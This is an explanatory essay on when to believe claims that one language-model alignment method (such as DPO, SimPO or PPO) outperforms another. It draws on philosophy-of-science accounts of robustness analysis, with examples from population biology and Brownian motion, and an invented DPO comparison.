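# When to trust a claim that one alignment method is better than another

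## What it means to say that one alignment method beats another

Alignment training adjusts a language model so that it behaves as its developers and users want. It follows pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever passage it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, supplied the name and then went on to state governors and gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has had alignment training, answered with two sentences about George W. Bush.

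Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this training, and *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) gathers 51 of them in one code base. The paper that introduces a method usually reports that the method beats an older one. This is a comparative claim, a statement that method A does better than method B on a named outcome, for a stated or implied range of settings. Later studies using other models or code have often found a different order. Philosophers of science use the term *robustness analysis* for checking whether a result persists across different tests or models and inferring something from the pattern. They have long disputed when a result that persists in this way deserves belief.

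### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method and usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. This loss has no term that penalizes bad answers. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model on preferred answers alone and found that the rejected answers became more probable too.

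Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds information about which answers are worse. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts their choices. The prediction follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes $\theta$ to maximise

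$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without it, training could move the model towards answers unlike any that the reward model was trained to score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained this way.

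Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. For each answer it calculates an *advantage*, the amount by which the reward exceeded expectation, and it makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. Another trained network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. PPO also clips its updates, so once the probability of a good answer has risen by a set fraction, say 20 per cent, raising it further in the same round doesn't improve the training objective. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the critic. The model writes several answers to one question, and their average reward serves as the expectation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. GRPO usually divides these differences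 by the group's standard deviation.

Direct preference methods do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the best known of them, DPO, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w)-\beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\big], \quad\text{where}\quad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

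- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of human (or machine) preferences. Each entry holds a prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over entries.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference model. The quantity $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of their two probabilities (the log-ratio), and it measures how much more probable an answer has become relative to the reference.
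- $\beta$ plays the part it has in RLHF: a larger value holds the model closer to the reference.
- $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scaled log-ratios into a probability that people prefer $y_w$, and the minus sign before the logarithm makes a high probability a low loss.

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss only to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can also fall while both answers become less probable, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

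The formula comes from the RLHF objective. The optimal solution to that objective is $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which takes a lot of computation to estimate, cancels and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$.

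Four methods related to DPO recur in the comparisons. Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). DPO's loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap between the answers widens. IPO gives the gap a fixed target and penalises the squared distance from it, so overshooting is penalised as much as falling short. This is meant to prevent DPO's drift towards giving a single answer with near certainty, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced pairs with single answers that someone has marked desirable or undesirable. Their method compares each answer's log-ratio with the model's average drift from the reference.

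*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model. Its loss scores each answer by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), where DPO uses the sum over the whole answer, and includes a set margin $\gamma$ by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage. It adds to the SFT loss a small term that shrinks as the odds of the chosen answer, $p/(1-p)$, rise relative to the odds of the rejected one.

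These direct methods normally learn *offline*, from a fixed set of answers, while PPO and GRPO learn *online*, from answers the model writes during training. Offline training takes less compute, but *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that it may not correct errors that arise only when a model continues from its own text.

### The parts of a comparative claim

A complete comparative claim has five parts: method A beats method B on outcome Y, by margin d, over a set S of settings. Published claims often leave some of these unstated. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches". Here A is SimPO, B is DPO and its variants, and Y is mainly how often a judging model prefers the answers. The margin d over DPO is "up to" 6.4 points on one benchmark and 7.5 on another. The quoted claim indicates S only through the word "consistently",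 but the main experiments cover two model families, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, each from two starting points. A reader who applies the result to a far larger model, or to arithmetic, is extending it to settings for which these experiments give no evidence.

A *setting* is one full combination of three things that an experimenter can vary:

- The *budget* is what a method has to work with, such as training compute, data and the number of hyperparameter trials. (Hyperparameters are values like $\beta$ or the learning rate that the experimenter must choose.) Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per method in their main comparison.
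- The *environment* is the base model, its size, the training data, the task and the measure on which the methods compete.
- The *implementation* is the code, default values, numerical precision and evaluation software that turn a named method into a run. Lambert notes that popular tools for RLHF differ in many such details, including how they initialise PPO's critic.

Readers need to check exactly what the outcome Y is. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes aligned outputs as helpful, harmless and honest, but most comparisons labelled "alignment" measure instruction following, summarising or mathematics, and seldom honesty or safety. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Meng and colleagues relied mainly on three instruction-following benchmarks. One of these, AlpacaEval 2, has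 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges whether each new answer is better than its own. Li scored methods mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Ethayarajh and colleagues came closer to measuring safety when they asked a judging model to weigh helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, but a single verdict doesn't show which of the three decided it. Lambert describes a period when developers added tests of truthfulness and safety to the early chat benchmarks, before attention moved to reasoning and tool use. Still, a reported win "at alignment" is usually a win at one of the tasks above, which is little reason to expect a more honest model.

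### Four senses of "better"

Even with Y settled, a set of settings can have more than one winner. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Setting | Budget | Environment | Implementation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 trials | small model | library X | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 40 trials | small model | library X | 66 | 62 | 57 |
| 3 | 4 trials | large model | library X | 70 | 50 | 58 |
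| 4 | 40 trials | large model | library X | 72 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 trials | large model | library Y | 48 | 45 | 56 |
| 6 | 40 trials | large model | library Y | 68 | 77 | 59 |
| Average | | | | 64 | 59 | 57.5 |
| Highest | | | | 72 | 80 | 60 |
| Lowest | | | | 48 | 40 | 55 |

Of three methods, A may have the highest average score, B the highest single score, and C the highest worst-case score, while none is best in every setting. Being better in every setting is the most demanding sense of "better". If one method leads another by at least d in every setting, its average, highest and lowest scores also lead by at least d, but a lead in any of those scores doesn't guarantee a lead in every setting.

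Which sense matters depends on the use. A laboratory that can run many trials cares about a method at its best, while a small team that must use the default values may care more about the worst case. The average depends on how the settings are weighted. B would have a higher average than A if the 40-trial settings carried more than about 77 per cent of the weight, with settings weighted equally within each group. A phrase like "up to" gives only the largest single difference, so it can be used in favour of either method. In this table, A beats B by up to 20 points, and B beats A by up to 9.

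The choice of S can also make a mixed result look uniform. If S leaves out setting 5, A beats C in every setting. If S contains only settings 4 and 6, B beats A in both. The settings vary in number of trials, model size and library, and a change in any of these can produce a *rank reversal*, a change of setting that makes the worse method the better one. B overtakes A when the number of trials increases from setting 3 to setting 4, and also when the model gets larger from setting 2 to setting 4. C overtakes A when the library changes from setting 3 to setting 5.

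Studies differ in what they mean by "better". Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method and compared the best results. Li held the data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule fixed and changed the loss. If two such studies disagree about a method, both may be right, because a method that does badly with shared settings can do well with settings chosen for it.

### Reproduction, replication and robustness

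Fields use the following terms differently. Here, to *reproduce* a run means to execute the same code on the same data with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) and get the same score. To *replicate* a result means to repeat the comparison in the same setting with fresh randomness, possibly by different people, and find the same winner by about the same margin. To show that a result is *robust* means to change the setting on purpose and find that the result stays the same across a stated range. A result is *fragile* if a reasonable change of setting could reverse it, or if it has been tested in too few settings to tell.

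Li's study shows how easily reproduction can be mistaken for replication. Li repeated training runs with different seeds, then discovered that a software fault had kept the seed from reaching the component that orders the training data, so the runs were identical. Their agreement confirmed that the program was deterministic but did not show how much scores vary by chance. Once the fault was fixed, DPO's scores on a 3-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 2 points, estimated from just two seeds. In that setting, a 1-point lead from a single run would mean little.

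"Robust" also describes models, in a different sense. A robust model keeps behaving well when its inputs change, for instance when a user rewords a request that it ought to refuse. We call a finding robust if its direction stays the same when the experiment changes. If ten teams with ten code bases all found that method A leaves models easier to trick than method B does, the finding would be robust even though A's models were not. Similarly, the name of RobustDPO, one of the DPO variants that Li tested, describes its training objective, not the stability of its place in a ranking.

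When a comparison does come out the same way in several settings, philosophers of science differ over what the agreement shows. Four views bear on alignment methods:

- Agreement counts as evidence to the extent that the tests could have failed independently of one another.
- A new test counts when it rules out a rival explanation, meaning a reason other than the method's merit why it came out ahead.
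- Agreement among simplified tests proves little about the target system, the model (often larger or already deployed) that the comparison is meant to inform us about.
- Rankings hold only under stated conditions, and the work of varied testing is to find out what those conditions are.

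## The view that agreement counts when tests can fail independently

The best-known slogan for this view comes from *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966), which discusses how to model populations that evolve, compete and live in changing surroundings. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore simplify, so their models are always partly false. When a simplified model yields a result, it is hard to tell whether the result depends on the biological assumption under study or on details added to make the mathematics manageable.

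Levins proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give similar results, the simplifications probably aren't responsible for those results. In Levins's words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* says that he was not offering a guarantee of truth.

One of Levins's examples is the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. His first model had two distinct habitats and described how well each type of organism did in both. The second had a continuous range of environments and assumed that success in one did not help in any other. Both left out genetics, so he added a third model, with one gene in two variants. The models agreed in their main results, and Levins called the proposition a robust theorem.

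Levins called another proposition fragile, that species which breed faster have smaller average populations, although two models supported it. The result follows from the standard equation for growth towards a ceiling $K$, and another biologist had derived it from predator–prey equations with no ceiling. In both models, however, a high breeding rate $r$ also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody had meant $r$ to represent and which may not happen in nature. Because the models shared this assumption, their agreement was weak evidence for the proposition. Levins noted that the result can reverse if the first equation includes predators that remove a fixed share $h$ of the population. The population then settles at $K(1-h/r)$, which is larger when $r$ is larger.

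The result of comparing two alignment methods can depend on details other than the methods themselves, such as the library, the base model and the model that judges the answers. If DPO beats another method in one library, a quirk of that library may be the reason. That explanation becomes much less likely if DPO also wins in a library that other people wrote from scratch.

### The arithmetic of independent errors

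Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explained why independence matters by contrasting a chain of reasoning with a set of parallel routes to one conclusion. If each step in a chain fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is about 17 per cent for five steps with $p = 0.3$. Adding parallel routes makes the conclusion safer, because if each route misleads independently with probability $p$, all $n$ mislead with probability $p^n$.

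A study misleads if it ranks method A above method B when A is no better. Suppose this happens with probability 0.3.

| Number of studies, all favouring A | Probability that all would mislead, $0.3^n$ | Probability that A is better, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.027 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.00243 | 99% |

The middle column uses Wimsatt's formula. The last column also assumes that the claim had a probability of one half beforehand and that a study has a 0.7 probability of favouring A when A is better. Each win for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so five wins multiply them by about 69.

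Agreement between studies with independent errors supports the claim that A is better than B only if each study is more likely to favour A when A is better. Wimsatt remarked that adding alternatives always increases reliability, since $p^n$, the probability that all $n$ tests fail, shrinks as tests are added whenever $p$ is below 1. A smaller $p^n$ doesn't guarantee, however, that agreement supports the claim. If five studies are run by people who invented A, tuned it carefully and hardly tuned B, each might favour A nine times in ten whether or not A is better. If A is no better, the probability that all five favour it is 0.59, which is lower than the 0.9 for one study. But five wins are just as probable if A is better, so they don't change the odds that it is.

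### Three senses of independence

Philosophers have meant at least three things by "independent". To see how they differ, suppose two studies compare A with B on the same base model but share no code. Let $H$ be the claim that A is better than B across base models of that size, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the findings that A did better in study 1 and study 2, respectively.

- *Independence of results* means that one finding has no bearing on how probable the other is: $\Pr(R_1 \,\&\, R_2) = \Pr(R_1)\Pr(R_2)$.
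- *Independence of reliability*, Wimsatt's sense, means that learning that one study misled us would not change the probability that the other did.
- *Independence of confirmation* means that $R_1$ supports $H$ to the same degree whether or not we already know $R_2$: $c(H, R_1 \mid R_2) = c(H, R_1)$, where $c$ measures how much a finding raises the probability of $H$. The same must hold with $R_1$ and $R_2$ exchanged.

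The two studies' results aren't independent, nor should they be, since good tests of the same claim should help predict each other's results. Even if the studies' errors were completely independent, a win for A in study 1 would raise the probability that A is better, and so the probability that A wins in study 2. With the numbers behind the table, the probability of a win in study 2 rises from 50 to 58 per cent.

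By the standard of independence of reliability, the two studies are only partly independent. If we learn that study 1 was misleading because its library computed B's loss wrongly, our trust in study 2 is unchanged, because it used other code. But if we learn that study 1 was misleading because its base model happened to suit A, then study 2 was probably misleading too, because it used the same base model. The shared base model is a possible *shared flaw*, one source of error that pushes several studies towards the same result.

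Independence of confirmation entered the debate from climate science. Lloyd, in *Varieties of Support and Confirmation of Climate Models*, argued that a climate model gains more support from fitting two distinct variables, with distinct data, than from fitting either alone. Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, carried the discussion on to agreement between models. The formal definition comes from Fitelson, in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, along with a pair of equations that are together sufficient for it:

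$$\Pr(R_1 \,\&\, R_2 \mid H) = \Pr(R_1 \mid H)\Pr(R_2 \mid H)$$
$$\Pr(R_1 \,\&\, R_2 \mid \neg H) = \Pr(R_1 \mid \neg H)\Pr(R_2 \mid \neg H)$$

The equations mean that once we know whether A is better, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows that when the equations hold, the likelihood ratios of separate findings multiply, so if each is above 1, the findings together support $H$ more than any does alone. The last column of the table relied on this result.

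Our two studies do not satisfy the second equation. If A is not better in general, a win in study 1 suggests that the shared base model suits A, which makes a win in study 2 more likely. Study 2 still adds support, because it makes a fault in the first library an unlikely explanation for both wins, but it adds less than it would have on its own.

Whether the two studies are independent depends on how broad the claim is. If $H$ is only that A beats B on this one base model, using that model can't make the results misleading about $H$, and the two studies may come close to satisfying both equations. Stegenga and Menon stress that independence in this sense is always relative to a hypothesis.

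They also argue that separate equipment and separate background theories, which many philosophers have taken to be enough, do not guarantee it. In their invented example, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, California. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, compared with 40 per cent of the others for each trait. A blond hair or a drop of type A blood at the scene would, on its own, raise the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower that probability from a half to a third. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't suggest that such cases are common.

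### Objections from shared assumptions and from Brownian motion

Orzack and Sober (1993) argued in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that Levins's method tries to confirm claims without observation. They also objected that Levins requires his models to share a biological assumption, which "guarantees that the models under consideration are not independent". If one model yields a result because of that assumption, the others probably will too.

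This objection is right that the results aren't independent, but Levins was making a different argument. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, divided each model into a common core $C$ and a variable part $V_i$. If $C$ implies the result when combined with each admissible $V_i$, then $C$ alone implies it. In practice nobody can list every alternative, so confidence that $C$ implies the result grows with the range that the variable parts cover. The models share a core deliberately, because the aim is to find out what that core implies. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* sets out a later version of the argument, by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, which requires the simplifying assumptions to be independent of one another but doesn't require independence of the core.

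On this view, two studies of DPO can both use DPO's loss without weakening the evidence from their agreement. Their shared base model does weaken it. Neither study varied the model, so their agreement can't show whether the methods' effects are general or specific to that model.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* raises the more general difficulty that some of the most famous arguments from agreement fail all three conditions. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen particles jiggling in water. He tried other pollens, then inorganic powders, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion. The motion persisted when later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. From this the physicist Jean Perrin eventually concluded that the liquid itself was in constant internal movement, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

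Schupbach goes through the conditions one at a time:

- An experiment with dust in water and another with dust in ethanol share nearly everything except the liquid, so seeing the motion in one makes it more probable in the other. Their results are not independent.
- Brown's experiments with pollen and with inorganic powder both used water. If the water or the way of suspending the particles was misleading him in one, it was probably misleading him in the other. Their reliability is not independent.
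- Motion in one kind of pollen supports Perrin's hypothesis less if we have already seen it in several other kinds. If a vital force in pollen were the cause, motion in one pollen would lead us to expect it in the rest. The experiments are not independent in their support.

A natural reply is that partial independence is enough. Wimsatt asked only for "at least partial independence". Claveau illustrates the idea with two physics experiments, OPERA and ICARUS, that tested whether neutrinos travel faster than light. They shared some possible sources of error but not all, so ICARUS could still check OPERA's result. Brown's experiments with pollen and with powder would count as partly independent in the same way.

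Schupbach answers that some of the experiments in the Brownian case come nowhere near independence, yet they did all that Perrin needed. He also sees no clear reason to think that less dependent experiments would have served Perrin better. On his account, a new test is worth adding if it rules out a rival explanation, so an experiment that differs from the last only in the particle used can be just what the argument needs.

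This answer damages the view as a description of what all good evidence from varied tests has in common, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. Stegenga and Menon defend the two equations on the grounds that evidence that satisfies them is certain to add support, even if much good evidence doesn't satisfy them. The partial version also gives sensible results in some of Schupbach's cases. It implies, as Schupbach himself judges, that a fifth pollen adds little after four others. Its weakness is that it treats overlap as a single quantity. Changing the lamp and changing the particle both reduce what two experiments share, but Brown could have learned whether the motion came from living matter only by changing the particle.

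### What the view asks of someone comparing alignment methods

Someone who accepts this view counts separate chances for error, and even many papers may contain few of them. Li's repeated runs are the extreme case, because a fault kept the random seed from having any effect. The probability that all such runs mislead is still $p$, however many of them agree.

Several measurements of one thing can share a weakness. Stegenga and Menon describe the 1944 work by Avery, MacLeod and McCarty on the substance that turns one type of bacterium into another. Six kinds of evidence, including chemical analysis, enzymes and ultraviolet absorption, suggested that the substance was DNA. Critics replied that all six depended on the same purification method, and that the chemical tests couldn't detect up to 5 per cent of leftover protein, which might be the real cause. The substance did turn out to be DNA,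 so dependence between tests weakens an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. In alignment research, a team that scores one pair of trained models on three benchmarks has much the same problem, because a faulty training run would affect all three scores.

Results from different authors may not be independent either. Wimsatt's main warning comes from research on group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all the mathematical models of group selection predicted that it would seldom matter, but the biologist Michael Wade found in experiments with flour beetles that it could overwhelm individual selection. He then examined twelve of the models and identified five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of these assumptions and five models made all five,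 although some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt attributed the shared assumptions to common habits of simplification. Alignment teams that have never met can likewise take their default hyperparameters, preference data and judging model from the same earlier paper.

Stegenga and Menon point out that a shared assumption matters only if there is a real chance that it is wrong. For example, two microscopes can both rely on wave optics without making their agreement less convincing. Similarly, alignment studies all train their models by calculating gradients, but this is no reason to discount their agreement. A shared judging model that may prefer longer answers is a better reason for doubt, particularly if one method tends to produce them.

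Experimenters can seldom check whether the two equations hold, as Stegenga and Menon concede, and no one knows the value of $p$ for a typical alignment study. As a cruder check, a reader can ask, for each component the studies share, whether an error in it could have put A ahead, and count the studies as a single test of that possibility. The two studies that share a base model but use different code bases then provide two tests of whether the code produced A's lead, and one test of whether the base model did.

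## The view that a new test counts when it rules out a rival explanation

If an error in a shared component could have put method A ahead, that error is a rival explanation of A's lead. Schupbach bases his account of robustness analysis on ruling out such explanations. He argues that a new test supports a claim if the claim leads us to expect the result we get, while a rival explanation that survived the earlier tests leads us to expect a different one.

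### Brown's pollen

When Brown first saw the motion, he was trying to find out how pollen fertilises a plant. He had chosen the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* because its pollen contains large, oblong particles that he hoped to follow. Many accounts of the discovery say that the pollen grains themselves moved, a mistake that *What Brown saw and you can too* (Pearle, Collett and colleagues, 2010) corrects. Brown saw much smaller particles that had come out of the grains, which botanists now identify as stores of starch and fat. A whole grain is about 100 micrometres across and jiggles by only 0.07 micrometres in a second, but Brown's lens could show no movement smaller than about 0.2 micrometres.

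In *A brief account of microscopical observations*, Brown concluded from repeated observation that neither currents nor evaporation caused the particles' motion, and that it "belonged to the particle itself". He then investigated what kind of particle could move this way. If the unusual shape of the *Clarkia* particles caused the motion, the rounder particles of other plants should have kept still, but they moved. So did particles from plants that had been dead for a century.

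For a while Brown thought that the motion was unique to male organs, and he used it to look for such organs in mosses and horsetails. Then he accidentally crushed some horsetail seeds, which released many more moving particles, and he found them in other parts of mosses too. He next supposed that the particles were the building blocks of all organic matter, until he ground up window glass, metals and the fragment of the Sphinx and saw the same motion. Each experiment ruled out an explanation he had taken seriously, but none gave him a better one. Pearle and colleagues report that in 1829 he described the motions as ones "for which I am unable to account".

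Later physicists tested causes outside the particle more thoroughly. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, describes how Louis Georges Gouy dealt with three of them in 1888:

- Traffic might have shaken the liquid, but the motion was the same at night in the countryside as by day near a busy street.
- Uneven temperature might have caused currents, but the motion continued after the liquid had had plenty of time to settle. Neighbouring particles also moved independently, whereas a current would have carried them along together.
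- The lamp might have been responsible, but Gouy cut the light a thousandfold and saw no change.

Smaller particles moved faster. We should expect this if molecules of the liquid strike each particle from all sides, because the blows are less likely to balance on a small surface than on a large one.

### The five conditions

Schupbach states formally what each of these experiments contributed. Let $H$ be the claim under test, here that movements inside the fluid cause the motion, and let $H'$ be a rival, that a vital force in organic matter causes it. $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ are results from different tests that all show the motion, $E$ is all the results so far, and $R_n$ is the same result from a new test. $\Pr(X \mid Y)$ is the probability of $X$ given $Y$, and $\neg$ means "not".

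He also needs a measure of how well a hypothesis $h$ explains a result $e$, and he takes one that he had developed with Jan Sprenger:

$$\varepsilon(e,h)=\frac{\Pr(h\mid e)-\Pr(h\mid \neg e)}{\Pr(h\mid e)+\Pr(h\mid \neg e)}$$

The measure compares how probable $h$ is if the result occurs with how probable $h$ is if it doesn't. It equals 1 if $h$ makes the result certain, 0 if $h$ makes no difference to the result's probability, and −1 if $h$ rules the result out. In $\varepsilon(e,h\mid p)$, we take $p$ as known throughout.

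A new test succeeds when five conditions hold:

- *Past detections.* The earlier tests all gave the result, so we know $E = R_1 \,\&\, \ldots \,\&\, R_{n-1}$. Brown had seen the motion in particles from many plants.
- *Success.* Both hypotheses explain those results to some degree: $\varepsilon(E,H)>0$ and $\varepsilon(E,H')>0$. A restless fluid would make particles from pollen move, and so would a vital force.
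- *Competition.* Either the two hypotheses can't both be true, $\Pr(H\,\&\,H')=0$, or $H$ no longer helps to explain $E$ once we accept $H'$, $\varepsilon(E,H\mid H')\le 0$. A vital force and a restless fluid could exist together, but someone who already believes in the vital force has no need of the fluid to explain moving pollen particles.
- *Discrimination.* Given $E$, the claim strongly explains getting the new result and the rival strongly explains not getting it: $\varepsilon(R_n,H\mid E)\approx 1$ and $\varepsilon(\neg R_n,H'\mid E)\approx 1$. Powdered stone should move if the fluid is the cause and lie still if a vital force is.
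- *New detection.* We carry out the test and learn $R_n$. The powdered stone moved.

Success and discrimination together imply that $\Pr(R_n\mid H\,\&\,E)$ is close to 1 and $\Pr(R_n\mid H'\,\&\,E)$ is close to 0, so the new result all but eliminates the rival. The benefit to the claim depends on how credible the rival had been. Let $C$ be the catch-all hypothesis that neither $H$ nor $H'$ is true. If $H$ and $H'$ exclude each other, Schupbach's result comes to

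$$\Pr(H\mid E\,\&\,R_n)\approx\frac{\Pr(H\mid E)}{\Pr(H\mid E)+\Pr(C\mid E)\,\Pr(R_n\mid C\,\&\,E)}.$$

Suppose that before the test the claim has a probability of 0.5, the rival 0.4 and the catch-all 0.1, and that the catch-all also predicts the result. Eliminating the rival raises the claim's probability to 0.83. If the rival had started at 0.02 and the catch-all at 0.48, eliminating the rival would raise the claim's probability to 0.51.

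### An invented claim about DPO

A hypothetical paper introduces a new preference loss and reports that, on two base models, a judging model picks the new method's answers 6 points more often than DPO's. The claim $H$ is that the new loss is better than DPO on this measure for models of about this size. But the developers tried forty combinations of hyperparameters for the new loss and four for DPO, which suggests a rival explanation, $H'$, that the extra tuning produced the lead.

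The two wins are the past detections, and either hypothesis would explain them. To discriminate between the two, someone runs the comparison again with forty trials for each method. If the loss is responsible, the lead should remain, and if the tuning is responsible, it should disappear. Chance could still spoil the test in either direction, so say that the claim gives a continued lead a probability of 0.9 and the rival gives it 0.2. Suppose also, for simplicity, that exactly one of the two is true and that we begin with equal credence in each. If the lead remains, the probability of the claim becomes

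$$\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.55}\approx 0.82,$$

and that of the rival falls to about 0.18. If the lead had disappeared, the claim would have fallen to 0.11.

With these numbers, the claim has an explanatory power of 0.76 over the continued lead, and the rival has an explanatory power of 0.66 over the lead's disappearance. Both are well below the near-perfect scores required by the discrimination condition, but the result is still good evidence for the claim.

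Tuning is one of several ordinary reasons a new method might come out ahead. The table lists seven, each with a *discriminating test*, whose expected outcome depends on whether the claim or that rival explanation is correct. If the claim is true, the new method should keep its lead in all seven tests.

| Rival explanation | Discriminating test | What the rival predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The new loss had more tuning | Give both methods the same number of trials over equally wide ranges | The lead disappears once DPO has as many trials |
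| The new loss used more compute | Train both methods with the same total compute | DPO catches up when it has the same compute |
| The judge favours longer answers, and the new loss produces them | Compare only answers of similar length | The lead disappears between answers of equal length |
| The new loss teaches a format that the scoring program or judge rewards | Put all answers into one format before scoring them | The lead disappears although the content of the answers is the same |
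| The developers had lucky seeds | Train both methods again with many fresh seeds | The differences scatter around zero |
| A quirk of one base model suits the new loss | Repeat the comparison on base models from other developers | The lead appears only on the original model and its close relatives |
| The new method's training data contained test questions | Score both methods on questions written after training | The lead remains on the old questions and disappears on the new ones |

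Longer answers may be more useful, in which case comparing answers of equal length hides part of a real advantage. A lead that disappears in that comparison is then weaker evidence against the claim. To explain a lead, leaked test data must have helped one method more than the other. If both methods started from the same base model, test questions seen in pretraining may have helped both. They explain the lead only if the new loss makes the model better at using what it has memorised.

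### Why a small change can be worth more than ten large ones

On this view, how varied a set of tests is depends on which rival explanations are still plausible. In *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science*, Winsberg applies the same principle to climate research, where several lines of evidence together strengthen the case for a claim whenever each rules out a *plausible* alternative. In alignment research, which alternatives are plausible depends on the design of the study. For instance, Li trained every method on the same data, so a difference in training data can't explain that study's ranking.

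Suppose a plausible rival to the invented claim is that the judge favours longer answers. The developers use the same judge to score their two models on ten more benchmarks, covering new subjects and languages, and the new loss wins all ten. If longer answers produced the first win, they would probably produce these too. If each win has a probability of 0.9 under the claim and 0.85 under the rival, and chance errors are independent, ten wins raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to only 0.64. A single comparison between answers of equal length, with the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 used above, raises it from 0.5 to 0.82. That test might need only a small change to the scoring program.

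Brown made this kind of mistake about a different question, the size of the smallest particles. He came to believe that they were about the same size in every material, between 1/15,000 and 1/20,000 of an inch across. Pearle and colleagues explain that his lens made any sufficiently small object look like a disc of roughly that width. He had looked at plants, coal, glass and metals, but always through the same lens, which he says he kept to make his observations consistent. The variety of materials was excellent evidence against a vital force, but it couldn't show whether the lens was at fault. When the optician Dollond examined one of the plant samples with a different microscope, the smallest particles measured no more than 1/30,000 of an inch.

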